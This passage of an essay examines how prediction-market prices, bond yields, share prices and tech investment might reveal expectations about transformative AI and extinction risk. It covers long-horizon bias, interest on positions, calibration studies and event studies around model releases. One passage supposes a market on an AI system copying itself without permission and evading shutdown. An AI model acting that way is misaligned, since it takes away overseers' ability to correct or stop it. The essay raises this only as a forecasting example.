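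How closely the price matches the traders' average belief depends on how much each of them bets. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, summarise two theoretical results. If traders don't mind risk and put all their money on the side they prefer, a price of p is compatible with any average belief from p² to 2p − p². For a 20-cent contract, that is anything from 4% to 36%. If traders instead choose their bets to maximise the logarithm of their wealth, and their beliefs are spread symmetrically, the price equals the average belief. (Prices can also lean towards an equal split between the listed outcomes, as they did in the laboratory markets.)

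### Why distant events are hard to price

A trader who buys a contract has to wait for the money. Let q be the true probability of the event and d the discount factor, the value today of a dollar paid when the contract resolves. At 4% interest, d is 0.96 for a one-year wait and 1/1.04¹⁰, or 0.68, for ten years.

A "yes" contract is worth qd today. A "no" contract costs 1 − p, where p is the price of "yes", and is worth (1 − q)d. So a trader who knows q, and cares only about average returns, will follow two rules:

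buy "yes" only if p < qd

buy "no" only if p > 1 − (1 − q)d

If an event has a 2% chance of happening within ten years, traders earn more on average from a savings account than from buying either "yes" or "no" whenever the "yes" price is between 1.4 and 34 cents. The price could therefore stay at 10 cents even if every trader knew that the true probability was 2%. To push it down, someone would have to buy "no" at 90 cents and wait ten years for an average of 98 cents, when the same 90 cents in a savings account would grow to $1.33.

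Real traders disagree about q, so some of them still trade. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) shows that, under fairly general conditions, waiting for the payout then pulls the price towards 50%, because the more probable side of a bet ties up more money. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives an example with a price near 20 cents. A two-cent error in the price offers a "yes" buyer a return of about 11%, but it offers a "no" buyer, who has to put up 80 cents, only 2.5%. People who think an unlikely event is overpriced are therefore the first to decide against trading. Economists call the resulting pattern, in which unlikely events are overpriced and likely ones underpriced, the favourite-longshot bias. They first noticed it in horse betting.

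### Interest on open positions

An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on the contracts people hold. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024, at 4.05%. It now pays 3.5% to American users with an average balance of at least $250. Interactive Brokers advertised 3.13% on similar contracts in July 2026. Polymarket offers 4%, but in March 2026 it did so on only 13 markets, which were about elections, political leaders and the war in Ukraine rather than AI.

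Kalshi calculates interest on the current market value of a position, so a trader who spends the interest on more of the same contract owns about 3.5% more contracts each year, whatever the price. After ten years, one contract has become 1.41. For someone who could earn 4% elsewhere, this narrows the price band around the 2% event from 1.4–34 cents to 1.9–6.6 cents.

A reader can use the same calculation to work backwards from a price to a probability. The table shows which probabilities are compatible with a price of 20 cents, meaning that a trader who knew the probability would have no reason to buy either side.

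| Time until the contract resolves | Contract pays no interest | Contract pays 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17% to 21% | 19.6% to 20.1% |
| 5 years | 3% to 24% | 18% to 20.5% |
| 10 years | 0 to 30% | 16% to 21% |

Interest narrows the band less if traders expect to earn more elsewhere. For someone who expects 7% a year from stocks, the band around the 2% event runs from 1 to 50 cents without interest and still runs from 1.4 to 30 cents with it.

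In February 2026, interest payments were still too new for anyone to measure their effect on long-dated contracts, so Maresca simulated markets in which language models traded. Lengthening the wait for a contract to resolve from four days to two years added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, whereas an earlier theoretical model implied about 6. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

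Human traders may respond to interest less neatly than language models, which other researchers have found to price assets more rationally. Intrade, the exchange that Page and Clemen studied, paid a bank rate of interest on balances above $20,000, but its long-dated prices were still biased. Page and Clemen suggest that keen gamblers and skilled traders both want more than a bank rate, because they can't use money locked in one contract for the next bet.

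### The exchanges' records

Page and Clemen analysed more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 Intrade markets on sports, politics and other subjects. Contracts that cost 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those that cost 80 cents paid out 87.4%. The errors were larger for political contracts, which paid out 10.9% and 92.8% of the time at those two prices, and for prices recorded more than 100 days before the result.

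In principle, a trader could have profited from this bias by buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below it, which would have returned an average of 9.55% in the later half of the data. But the profit disappears for anyone who discounts the future at 25% a year, which may be why traders hadn't eliminated the bias.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzes 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. It measures calibration with a slope, which is the number that a price's log odds must be multiplied by to match how often the events happened. A slope of 1 is perfect, and a higher slope means that prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the final hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead, but it varied a lot between topics.

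| Subject | 12 to 24 hours ahead | 2 days to a week ahead | More than a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

The sports column is consistent with waiting causing the bias, but the politics column isn't, because political prices were too close to 50% even on the last day, when waiting costs almost nothing. Le suggests this happens because committed supporters of opposing sides make large bets that cancel out.

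Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts, counting both sides of each trade. Contracts with higher prices won more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money after fees. The wait for a payout can't explain these losses, because none of the prices was from more than ten days before the market closed. A model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overrate small probabilities reproduces the pattern, so paying interest probably won't remove all of the bias.

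Low-priced contracts are a particular concern when estimating the risk of rare AI disasters. If events priced at 5 cents happen 3% of the time, the price overstates the risk by two-thirds.

A biased price can still be informative. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on 188,509 Polymarket markets, found the favourite-longshot bias in every subject. Its skill score, which is 0 for always forecasting the base rate and 1 for perfect forecasts, was highest for politics (0.565) and lowest for sports (0.264). But Le found that on Polymarket, too, political prices needed a larger correction than sports prices. Political prices separated likely events from unlikely ones well, but the gap between those prices was too small.

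### Correcting a quoted price

Le's slopes give a simple correction for horizon:

corrected odds = (odds implied by the price)^slope

Suppose a contract on an AI milestone costs 20 cents and has more than a month to run. The price implies odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. With the average slope of 1.32, the corrected odds are 0.25^1.32, or about 0.16, which is a probability of 14%. This is close to the 15.3% that Page and Clemen found for 20-cent contracts on a different exchange.

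The right slope for AI is unknown because neither study has a category for it. If AI contracts behave like political ones, the corrected probability is 8%, and if they behave like entertainment ones, it is 21%. Le's longest category also combines contracts with two months left and contracts with two years left, so a ten-year AI contract might need a larger correction than any of these. Le fitted the slopes to prices between 5 and 95 cents, so the formula is poorly suited to a disaster contract that costs 1 cent.

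### How forecasts about AI have scored

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 analysis, scores AI markets separately. Manifold is a site where people trade with play money on questions that users write. The analysis calculated skill scores at three points in each market's life.

| Topic | Markets | 3 days after opening | Halfway | 3 days before resolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
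| US politics | 6,146 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| AI in general | 4,215 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics | 400 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Early prices in AI markets were only slightly more accurate than the base rate. Across all topics, early prices in markets that lasted about a year were barely more accurate than the base rate, and they were about eight percentage points too high on average.

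A commenter pointed out that the analysis had selected markets using facts that nobody knew at the time, such as how long each one would last. The author agreed and said the post would come down. The flaw is serious for questions about whether AI will reach a milestone by a given date. A market on whether AI will pass some test by 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so markets that last for years resolve no disproportionately often. Their early prices will look too high in hindsight even if they were reasonable. The finding about year-long markets is therefore suggestive at best.

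Forecasters on Metaculus don't stake money, so they lose no interest while waiting for a question to resolve. In data from about 2021 on 798 resolved yes-or-no questions, the community was slightly less accurate at longer range, with a Brier score of 0.151 for forecasts less than a year ahead and about 0.17 for longer ones. But events more than a year away happened less often than the community had forecast, so at least some long-range errors are not caused by interest rates.

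Comparing scores across time horizons is unreliable because people ask different questions about the near and distant future. On PredictionBook, another site where users don't bet money, forecasts more than five years ahead scored 0.140, better than the 0.162 for forecasts within a year. The most likely reason is that the long-range questions were easier.

Real-money markets on AI are few and mostly short-term. The magazine Asterisk (2026) counted dozens of them on Kalshi and Polymarket, with about $25 million in trading. Many ask which company will have the top model on a given date. Kalshi settles its weekly version using Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, which AI experts don't regard as a credible measure. The article's author, who has built prediction markets professionally, thinks these markets are not good enough to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation.

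More trading might make prices more reliable. Asterisk found that higher volume was associated with better accuracy, but only in markets lasting at least 90 days. Page and Clemen found that volume made no significant difference to calibration. More traders may bring in more information about AI without removing prices' bias towards 50%.

### Contracts on human extinction

A contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction within ten years is worthless to its owner even if the event happens, because nobody will be alive to collect the dollar. A trader who plans to hold the contract to the end should pay nothing for it, however high they think the risk is.

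A "no" contract on human extinction pays $1 if people survive, and a savings account also pays out only if they do. Someone choosing between the two can ignore the risk of extinction, since it makes both equally worthless. The "no" contract is the better choice if it costs less than 68 cents, the present value of $1 in ten years at 4% interest. The "yes" price can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 32 cents, whether traders put the risk at 0.01% or 50%. If the market pays 3.5% interest on positions, the range shrinks to 0 to 5 cents, but it still doesn't depend on the risk.

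Some people might buy "yes" on an extinction contract hoping to sell it later to someone more frightened, in which case the price would reflect guesses about other people's fear. Beliefs about extinction could also change how much people save, which is a reason to look at interest rates instead of contract prices.

A pessimist and an optimist can try to avoid the problem by reversing the order of payment. The optimist gives the pessimist $100 to spend now, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum in ten years if humanity is still here. However, an ordinary bank loan works the same way, because it would also go unpaid after extinction. A pessimist should accept the bet only if it is cheaper than borrowing from a bank, so its terms would mostly reflect interest rates.

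Contracts on disasters that leave survivors are more informative than contracts on human extinction, but the exchange would also have to survive to pay out. If traders doubt that it would, they will pay less for "yes" than the probability justifies. If they expect to need money badly after a disaster, they may pay more, as people do for insurance. A price of 3 cents could result from either effect or both.

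### Substitutes for an extinction contract

One alternative is a conditional market, in which trades count only if some condition holds and everyone gets their money back if it doesn't. Traders could bet on whether AI will cause a major disaster if a government passes a certain safety law, and on whether it will if the government doesn't. The difference between the two prices might seem to show how much the law would help. But laws often pass because something has gone wrong, as in this invented example:

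| | Probability | Chance the law passes | Chance of disaster with the law | Chance of disaster without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shows alarming behaviour | 20% | 90% | 30% | 40% |
| AI shows no alarming behaviour | 80% | 10% | 2% | 4% |

The law reduces the danger in both rows, but an accurate market would still price a disaster at 21 cents if the law passes and 5 cents if it doesn't, because the law usually passes in the futures where AI is already behaving badly. A reader who took the prices as evidence about the law's effect would conclude that it roughly quadruples the risk. Conditional markets also don't help the holder of an extinction contract collect. Low demand is another obstacle. Asterisk reports that Metaculus has tried conditional questions but that the people who might use the answers haven't taken them up.

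Organisers can instead pay forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, as the 2022 tournament did, so that nobody has to wait until 2100 for a score. If the other group is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer may be to think carefully about the question. But the reward depends on agreement rather than truth. A forecaster who believes the risk of extinction is 10%, but expects the others to say 1%, will earn most by answering 1%. If everyone reasons this way, a mistaken consensus can persist, and nothing short of extinction would necessarily correct it.

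Markets on early warning signs avoid both problems, because people will be around to see the result and collect. Traders could bet on whether an AI system will copy itself without permission, or on whether one will cause $100 billion of damage. But prediction markets have a mixed record on other dangers. Asterisk found that they are useful for following crises already in the news, but found no sign that they detect new ones. In 2021, a week before the Omicron variant hit, a Kalshi contract was trading at a 3% chance that German COVID cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December, and they did. Kalshi's COVID markets attracted only about $8,000 of trading each.

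Even when a market prices a warning sign accurately, forecasters still have to estimate how likely extinction is to follow. Suppose traders correctly give a 10% chance that an AI system will copy itself and evade shutdown by 2030. A sceptic who thinks extinction would follow 1% of the time gets a risk of 0.1% from this route. Someone who accepts the same market price but thinks extinction would follow half the time gets 5%, which is fifty times higher.

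## What bond and share prices say about AI

Far more money is at stake in bond markets than in prediction markets on AI. The US government has nearly $32 trillion of tradable debt (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*), and some of its buyers are lending for thirty years. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that the interest rates these lenders accept can help forecast when transformative AI (AI that changes human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive. Even if this is right, interest rates provide almost no information about whether transformative AI will turn out well.

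### Why expecting AI should raise interest rates

If you expect to be ten times richer in twenty years, an extra $1,000 would matter much less to you then than it does now, so you have little reason to save it. If you expect to be dead by then, you have no reason to save it. When many people hold either expectation, fewer lend and more want to borrow, so borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation.

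Economists express this in an equation. With the risk of extinction written as a separate term, it is:

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²v + m

Here r is the yearly real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer money now to money later, other things being equal), g is the expected growth of people's spending, v is the variance of that growth, and m is the yearly risk of extinction. The number θ measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. When θ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich cares half as much about an extra dollar.

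If θ is 1 and impatience is 1%, steady growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Chow and colleagues assume that if AI goes well, growth would rise to 30% a year, which would put the rate at 31%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate.

Uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate because people save more when they might become poor. The equation gives a rate of 6% if growth is certain to be 5%, but only 1.5% if growth is expected to average 5% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

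### Why abundance and extinction look the same

Suppose a bond will pay $1,000 in 30 years and yields 2% a year, so that it costs $549. Traders then decide there is a 20% chance that money will have lost its value by the time the bond pays out. The payment is worth having in only 80% of possible futures, so they will pay only 80% of the old price, or $439. At that price the bond yields 2.74%. The increase is:

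−ln(1 − 0.2) ÷ 30 = 0.0074, or 0.74 percentage points

This calculation leaves out why money loses its value. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that a dollar would be useless if humans went extinct, but also in an economy so rich that everyone could have whatever they wanted.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Chance of abundance within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year yield |
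|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0.74 points |
| 10% | 10% | 0.74 points |
| 0% | 20% | 0.74 points |
| 49% | 1% | 2.31 points |
| 1% | 49% | 2.31 points |

The two causes remain hard to tell apart when abundance means fast growth instead of unlimited wealth. In an online post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put a well-known forecast of AI's arrival into a model of this kind. Under the forecast, transformative AI had a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, and the annual chance later rose to 4%. They assumed a 15% chance that its arrival would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would bring 30% growth. The model's 30-year real rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. With the same arrival forecast, the rate was 5.8% if AI had no chance of causing extinction and 6.3% if it was certain to, a difference of only half a percentage point.

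The arrival date makes a much bigger difference. In the same model, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 0.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, a 20% chance adds 1.1 points and a 45% chance adds about 3. A 50% chance by 2027 adds 13 points. When Chow and colleagues published the post in January 2023, the actual 30-year rate was about 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was badly wrong.

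### Evidence across countries

The argument depends on real rates rising when people expect faster growth. Economists have struggled to test this because most bonds pay a fixed sum, so the real rate depends on how much inflation people expect. Chow and colleagues mainly used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. They compared ten-year real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years.

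In these data, countries and years with expected growth one percentage point higher had real rates about 0.6 points higher, and growth forecasts accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the variation in rates. In a larger sample from 89 countries, which used ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts, the difference in rates was about 0.2 points, and growth forecasts accounted for only 1% of the variation. When Chow and colleagues looked at changes over time instead of levels, rates rose about half a point on average when expected growth rose one point, but growth forecasts still accounted for no more than a tenth of the variation.

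The link between expected growth and interest rates seems real but weak, and the evidence for it comes from small changes. To avoid outliers, the main regressions on changes excluded cases where a country's growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. In the AI scenario, growth jumps by about 28 points. Chow and colleagues expect a change that large to overwhelm everything else that affects interest rates. They may well be right, but there is no historical data from any country that could confirm it.

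Evidence about the effect of extinction risk is weaker still, because it comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show what happens to interest rates when everyone faces the same danger.

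### What current rates could mean

Long-term real rates have risen a lot since 2023. A German market report, *US-Anleihen* (2026), gives a yield of 3.19% on 30-year inflation-linked US bonds on 23 November 2026. Ten-year bonds of the same kind yielded 2.78%, about a percentage point more than a year earlier. On 19 November, the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

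To convert the rise into a probability by running the bond calculation backwards, a reader has to know what the rate would have been if nobody expected transformative AI.

| Assumed 30-year rate without AI | Gap to the November 2026 rate | Implied chance that money loses its value within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% (the model's figure) | 0.4 points | 11% |
| 1.6% (the rate at the end of 2022) | 1.6 points | 38% |
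| −0.6% (the rate at the end of 2021) | 3.8 points | 68% |

The true figure could also be close to zero, because high rates have many other possible explanations. Richter blames fear of inflation and the growing supply of government debt. The German report points to the US central bank, which traders expected to raise its own rate in December. Mint's *Inflation protection is on sale* adds faster economic growth and AI companies' huge demand for finance. Borrowing to build data centres can push up rates even if no lender expects AI to transform the world.

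The 30-year real interest rate rose by about two percentage points during 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, but Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy were much more plausible causes than AI.

### Can informed investors move the rate?

One critic of the interest-rate argument replied that well-informed investors can't profit from expecting transformative AI. In the critic's example, an asset pays $100 the day after the AI arrives, when money is worthless. The last owner gains nothing from holding it, so nobody should want to buy it from the previous owner. The same reasoning applies to every earlier sale, back to today.

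The critic argued that an investor who expects AI soon would do better to spend more now, but that even a billionaire's spending is tiny compared with the world's savings. Rates would rise only once tens of millions of people began to save less. If the critic is right, long-term rates reflect the expectations of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed traders.

Chow and colleagues point out that an investor who bets against bonds doesn't have to wait for transformative AI to arrive before collecting. If other traders come to expect it five years ahead, interest rates will rise and bond prices will fall then, and the investor will have time to spend the winnings. A fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points.

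I think this answers the critic only if other traders change their minds in time. Chow and colleagues accept that the bet fails if AI kills everyone overnight, before traders notice. Someone who bets on rising rates is therefore betting partly on what other traders will believe, like someone who buys an extinction contract hoping to resell it.

### Who gets the money

The equation represents everyone as one person whose spending grows with the economy. But AI could make the economy grow quickly while many workers lose their jobs, and workers who fear that have good reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy people have more influence on asset prices, and that 30% growth could hardly happen without benefiting most people.

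Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca show how much the effect of AI expectations on interest rates depends on who owns the AI. In the first, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a household's wealth when AI is invented determines how much AI labour it controls afterwards. Households therefore compete to build up wealth in advance, and one-year interest rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

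Maresca (2026), in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, reaches almost the opposite result. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI in this model moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may miss those gains, and their wages may lose value, so they want more protection.

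Even if everyone shares the gains from AI, interest rates might not change. If AI creates new things to buy, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people may value an extra dollar as much as they did when they were poorer. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this exception. Low interest rates are therefore evidence against transformative AI arriving soon only if there is reason to reject these other explanations.

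### Why share prices are harder to read

The share prices of AI companies depend on more unknowns than bond prices do, although they seem a more direct measure. Transformative AI might come from a company whose shares the public can't buy, or a government might seize the profits. Extinction would make every share worthless, so fear of it should lower share prices, while hope of abundance may raise them.

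Faster growth can reduce share prices. A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at the interest rate, and faster growth raises both the dividends and the interest rate. If dividends grow forever at rate g and the interest rate is r, the price is next year's dividend divided by (r − g). Suppose there is no uncertainty, people discount future well-being by 3% a year out of impatience, and expected growth rises from 2% to 3%.

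| How fast extra money loses value (θ) | Interest rate | Price per $1 of next year's dividend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises from 4% to 4.5% | rises from $50 to $67 |
| 1 | rises from 5% to 6% | stays at $33 |
| 2 | rises from 7% to 9% | falls from $20 to $17 |

Economists disagree about θ, so they can't be sure whether good news about growth should raise or lower the average share price. One company's shares can still rise because traders expect it to take business from others, which doesn't require AI to transform anything.

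### Bond yields around new AI models

Researchers can check whether interest rates move when news about AI arrives, instead of interpreting their level. In a study revised in July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

Bond yields fell around the releases of impressive AI models, although they should have risen if expectations of AI raise interest rates. At some maturities the average fall was more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points), and yields stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

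A lot else happened in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the changes around releases with changes around randomly chosen dates, using 5,000 sets of dates. They also split the releases by whether Metaculus's forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around the release. It moved earlier for 17 releases, which they read as good news about AI progress, and later for 13. The table gives the probability of changes at least this large if releases had no effect on bonds, corrected for testing many bonds.

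| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% |
| 17 with good news | 0.7% | 4% |
| 13 with bad news | 98% | 74% |

The good-news result is fairly robust. Its direction stays the same when the researchers drop any one, two or three releases, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But in a second test, which shifts the bond data in time and makes no assumption about how companies choose release dates, the effect is clear only in the shorter window. More than half of the releases were in 2025, often so close together that their windows overlap.

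What investors learned from the releases is much less clear. In the earlier calculation, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in a 30-year yield would mean that the chance of money losing its value had dropped from 20% to about 17.6%. That could be because investors had become less afraid of extinction or because they had given up some hope of abundance. Yields might also have fallen because investors expected slower growth.

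These explanations also imply implausibly large changes in belief. In a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi find that an average release would have to lower the yearly chance of extinction or abundance by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. Investors would therefore have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, or about 59% over thirty years. That alone would have added almost three points to the 30-year real rate, which was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

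Other evidence also suggests that a change in the chance of extinction or abundance doesn't fully explain the bond price movements around the releases. Either outcome would make both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds worthless, so a change in its chance should move the prices of two such bonds that mature on the same day by the same proportion. But long-dated ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that traders also expected less inflation.

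Andrews and Farboodi consider several explanations that don't involve pessimism about growth. One is Maresca's, in which AI enriches shareholders but not the people who set the price of safe bonds. Another is that the gains go to rich households, which save most of what they receive and lend it out, pushing rates down. A third is that faster growth would make US government bonds safer by making the debt easier to repay, but the price of insurance against a US default hardly changed around the releases.

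None of these explains why bad news didn't raise yields. The news may not have been very bad, since even around those 13 releases forecasters on average became slightly more confident that human-level AI would exist by 2040. The S&P 500 and the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia mostly moved no more than they did around random dates.

### Growth inferred from AI investment

Companies' investments also reveal what they expect from AI. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) examine capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022 and which they project will total $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. They ask how much more productive AI equipment must have become for that spending to break even.

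The calculation assumes that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and that the $155 billion in 2022 only replaced what wore out, so the companies started with $620 billion of equipment. If AI becomes k times as productive, they will want k times as much. They have to buy the extra equipment once and then replace a quarter of the larger stock every year:

2,452 = (620k − 620 + 155) + 3 × 155k

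This gives k = 2.7. On its own, a productivity gain of that size in AI would make the US economy about 5% larger by 2030.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more possible jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, and give each a 50% chance.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Total addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% |
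| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% |

The probabilities are the same as those of getting no heads, one head or two heads from two tosses of a fair coin, although they look like a market forecast. The paper describes the 50% as the "least informative prior", and in slides for a talk Wachter and Wachter call it the maximum-entropy choice, after the rule that picks the most spread-out probabilities. They point out that published forecasts of AI are very uncertain, which is a reason to avoid a number near 0 or 100% but doesn't justify 50% in particular.

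The choice has a large effect on the forecast, as the averages below show.

| Assumption | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity | Average addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a jump each year | 64% | 32% | 4% | 12% |
| 50% chance each year | 25% | 50% | 25% | 26% |
| 80% chance each year | 4% | 32% | 64% | 44% |
| Equal probability for each scenario | 33% | 33% | 33% | 28% |

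The last row also uses maximum entropy, but applies it to the three scenarios instead of the two years. This raises the probability of a singularity from 25% to 33% without any new information about AI. The investment data help determine the size of a jump, but the researchers assumed the prior probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.

Wachter and Wachter do use market prices for the years after 2030. They infer from share prices and dividends that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year, which would require a 4% yearly chance of another jump. This assumes that investors demand a return 5 percentage points higher on shares than on safe bonds. If they demand only 3 points more, the implied chance falls below 3%.

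Even the size of the first jump reflects what managers believe, and they could be wrong, as telecommunications companies were when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each of the five companies may also be building as if it will win most of the market, though at most one of them can. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter therefore treat the estimate of 2.7 as an upper limit if managers are too optimistic, though other adjustments would raise it.

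Their model gives another reason why modest interest rates don't prove that investors expect little from AI. In the model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but it comes in rare, unpredictable jumps, so people save as a precaution. If they are moderately averse to risk, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

None of the scenarios includes extinction, and investment would be a poor guide to its probability anyway. An executive who gave extinction a 20% chance would still have reason to build data centres, because rivals might otherwise take the market in the other 80% of futures.

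### From prices to the chance of a good outcome

The event study is good evidence that bond investors react to AI news, with yields moving about a tenth of a percentage point over several weeks. Turning that reaction into a probability requires choosing a model, and plausible models differ even on whether good news should raise or lower yields.

Asset prices depend on how much people value an extra dollar in each possible future, as well as on how likely that future is, so more liquid markets or better data wouldn't remove this problem. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 50% chance AI makes the future wonderful and a 50% chance that life continues much as before. If people in the wonderful future are so rich that an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to them, an asset that pays $1 only in that future will cost about 9% as much as one that pays $1 in both. Someone who read that price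 as a probability would put the chance of the wonderful future at 9%, although every trader believes it is 50%.

Extinction would make money worthless to investors, just as it would to holders of event contracts, so prices can be used to compare only futures in which people survive.

Nobody can correct these distortions from experience, because bond traders have never priced the approach of transformative AI and then seen the outcome.
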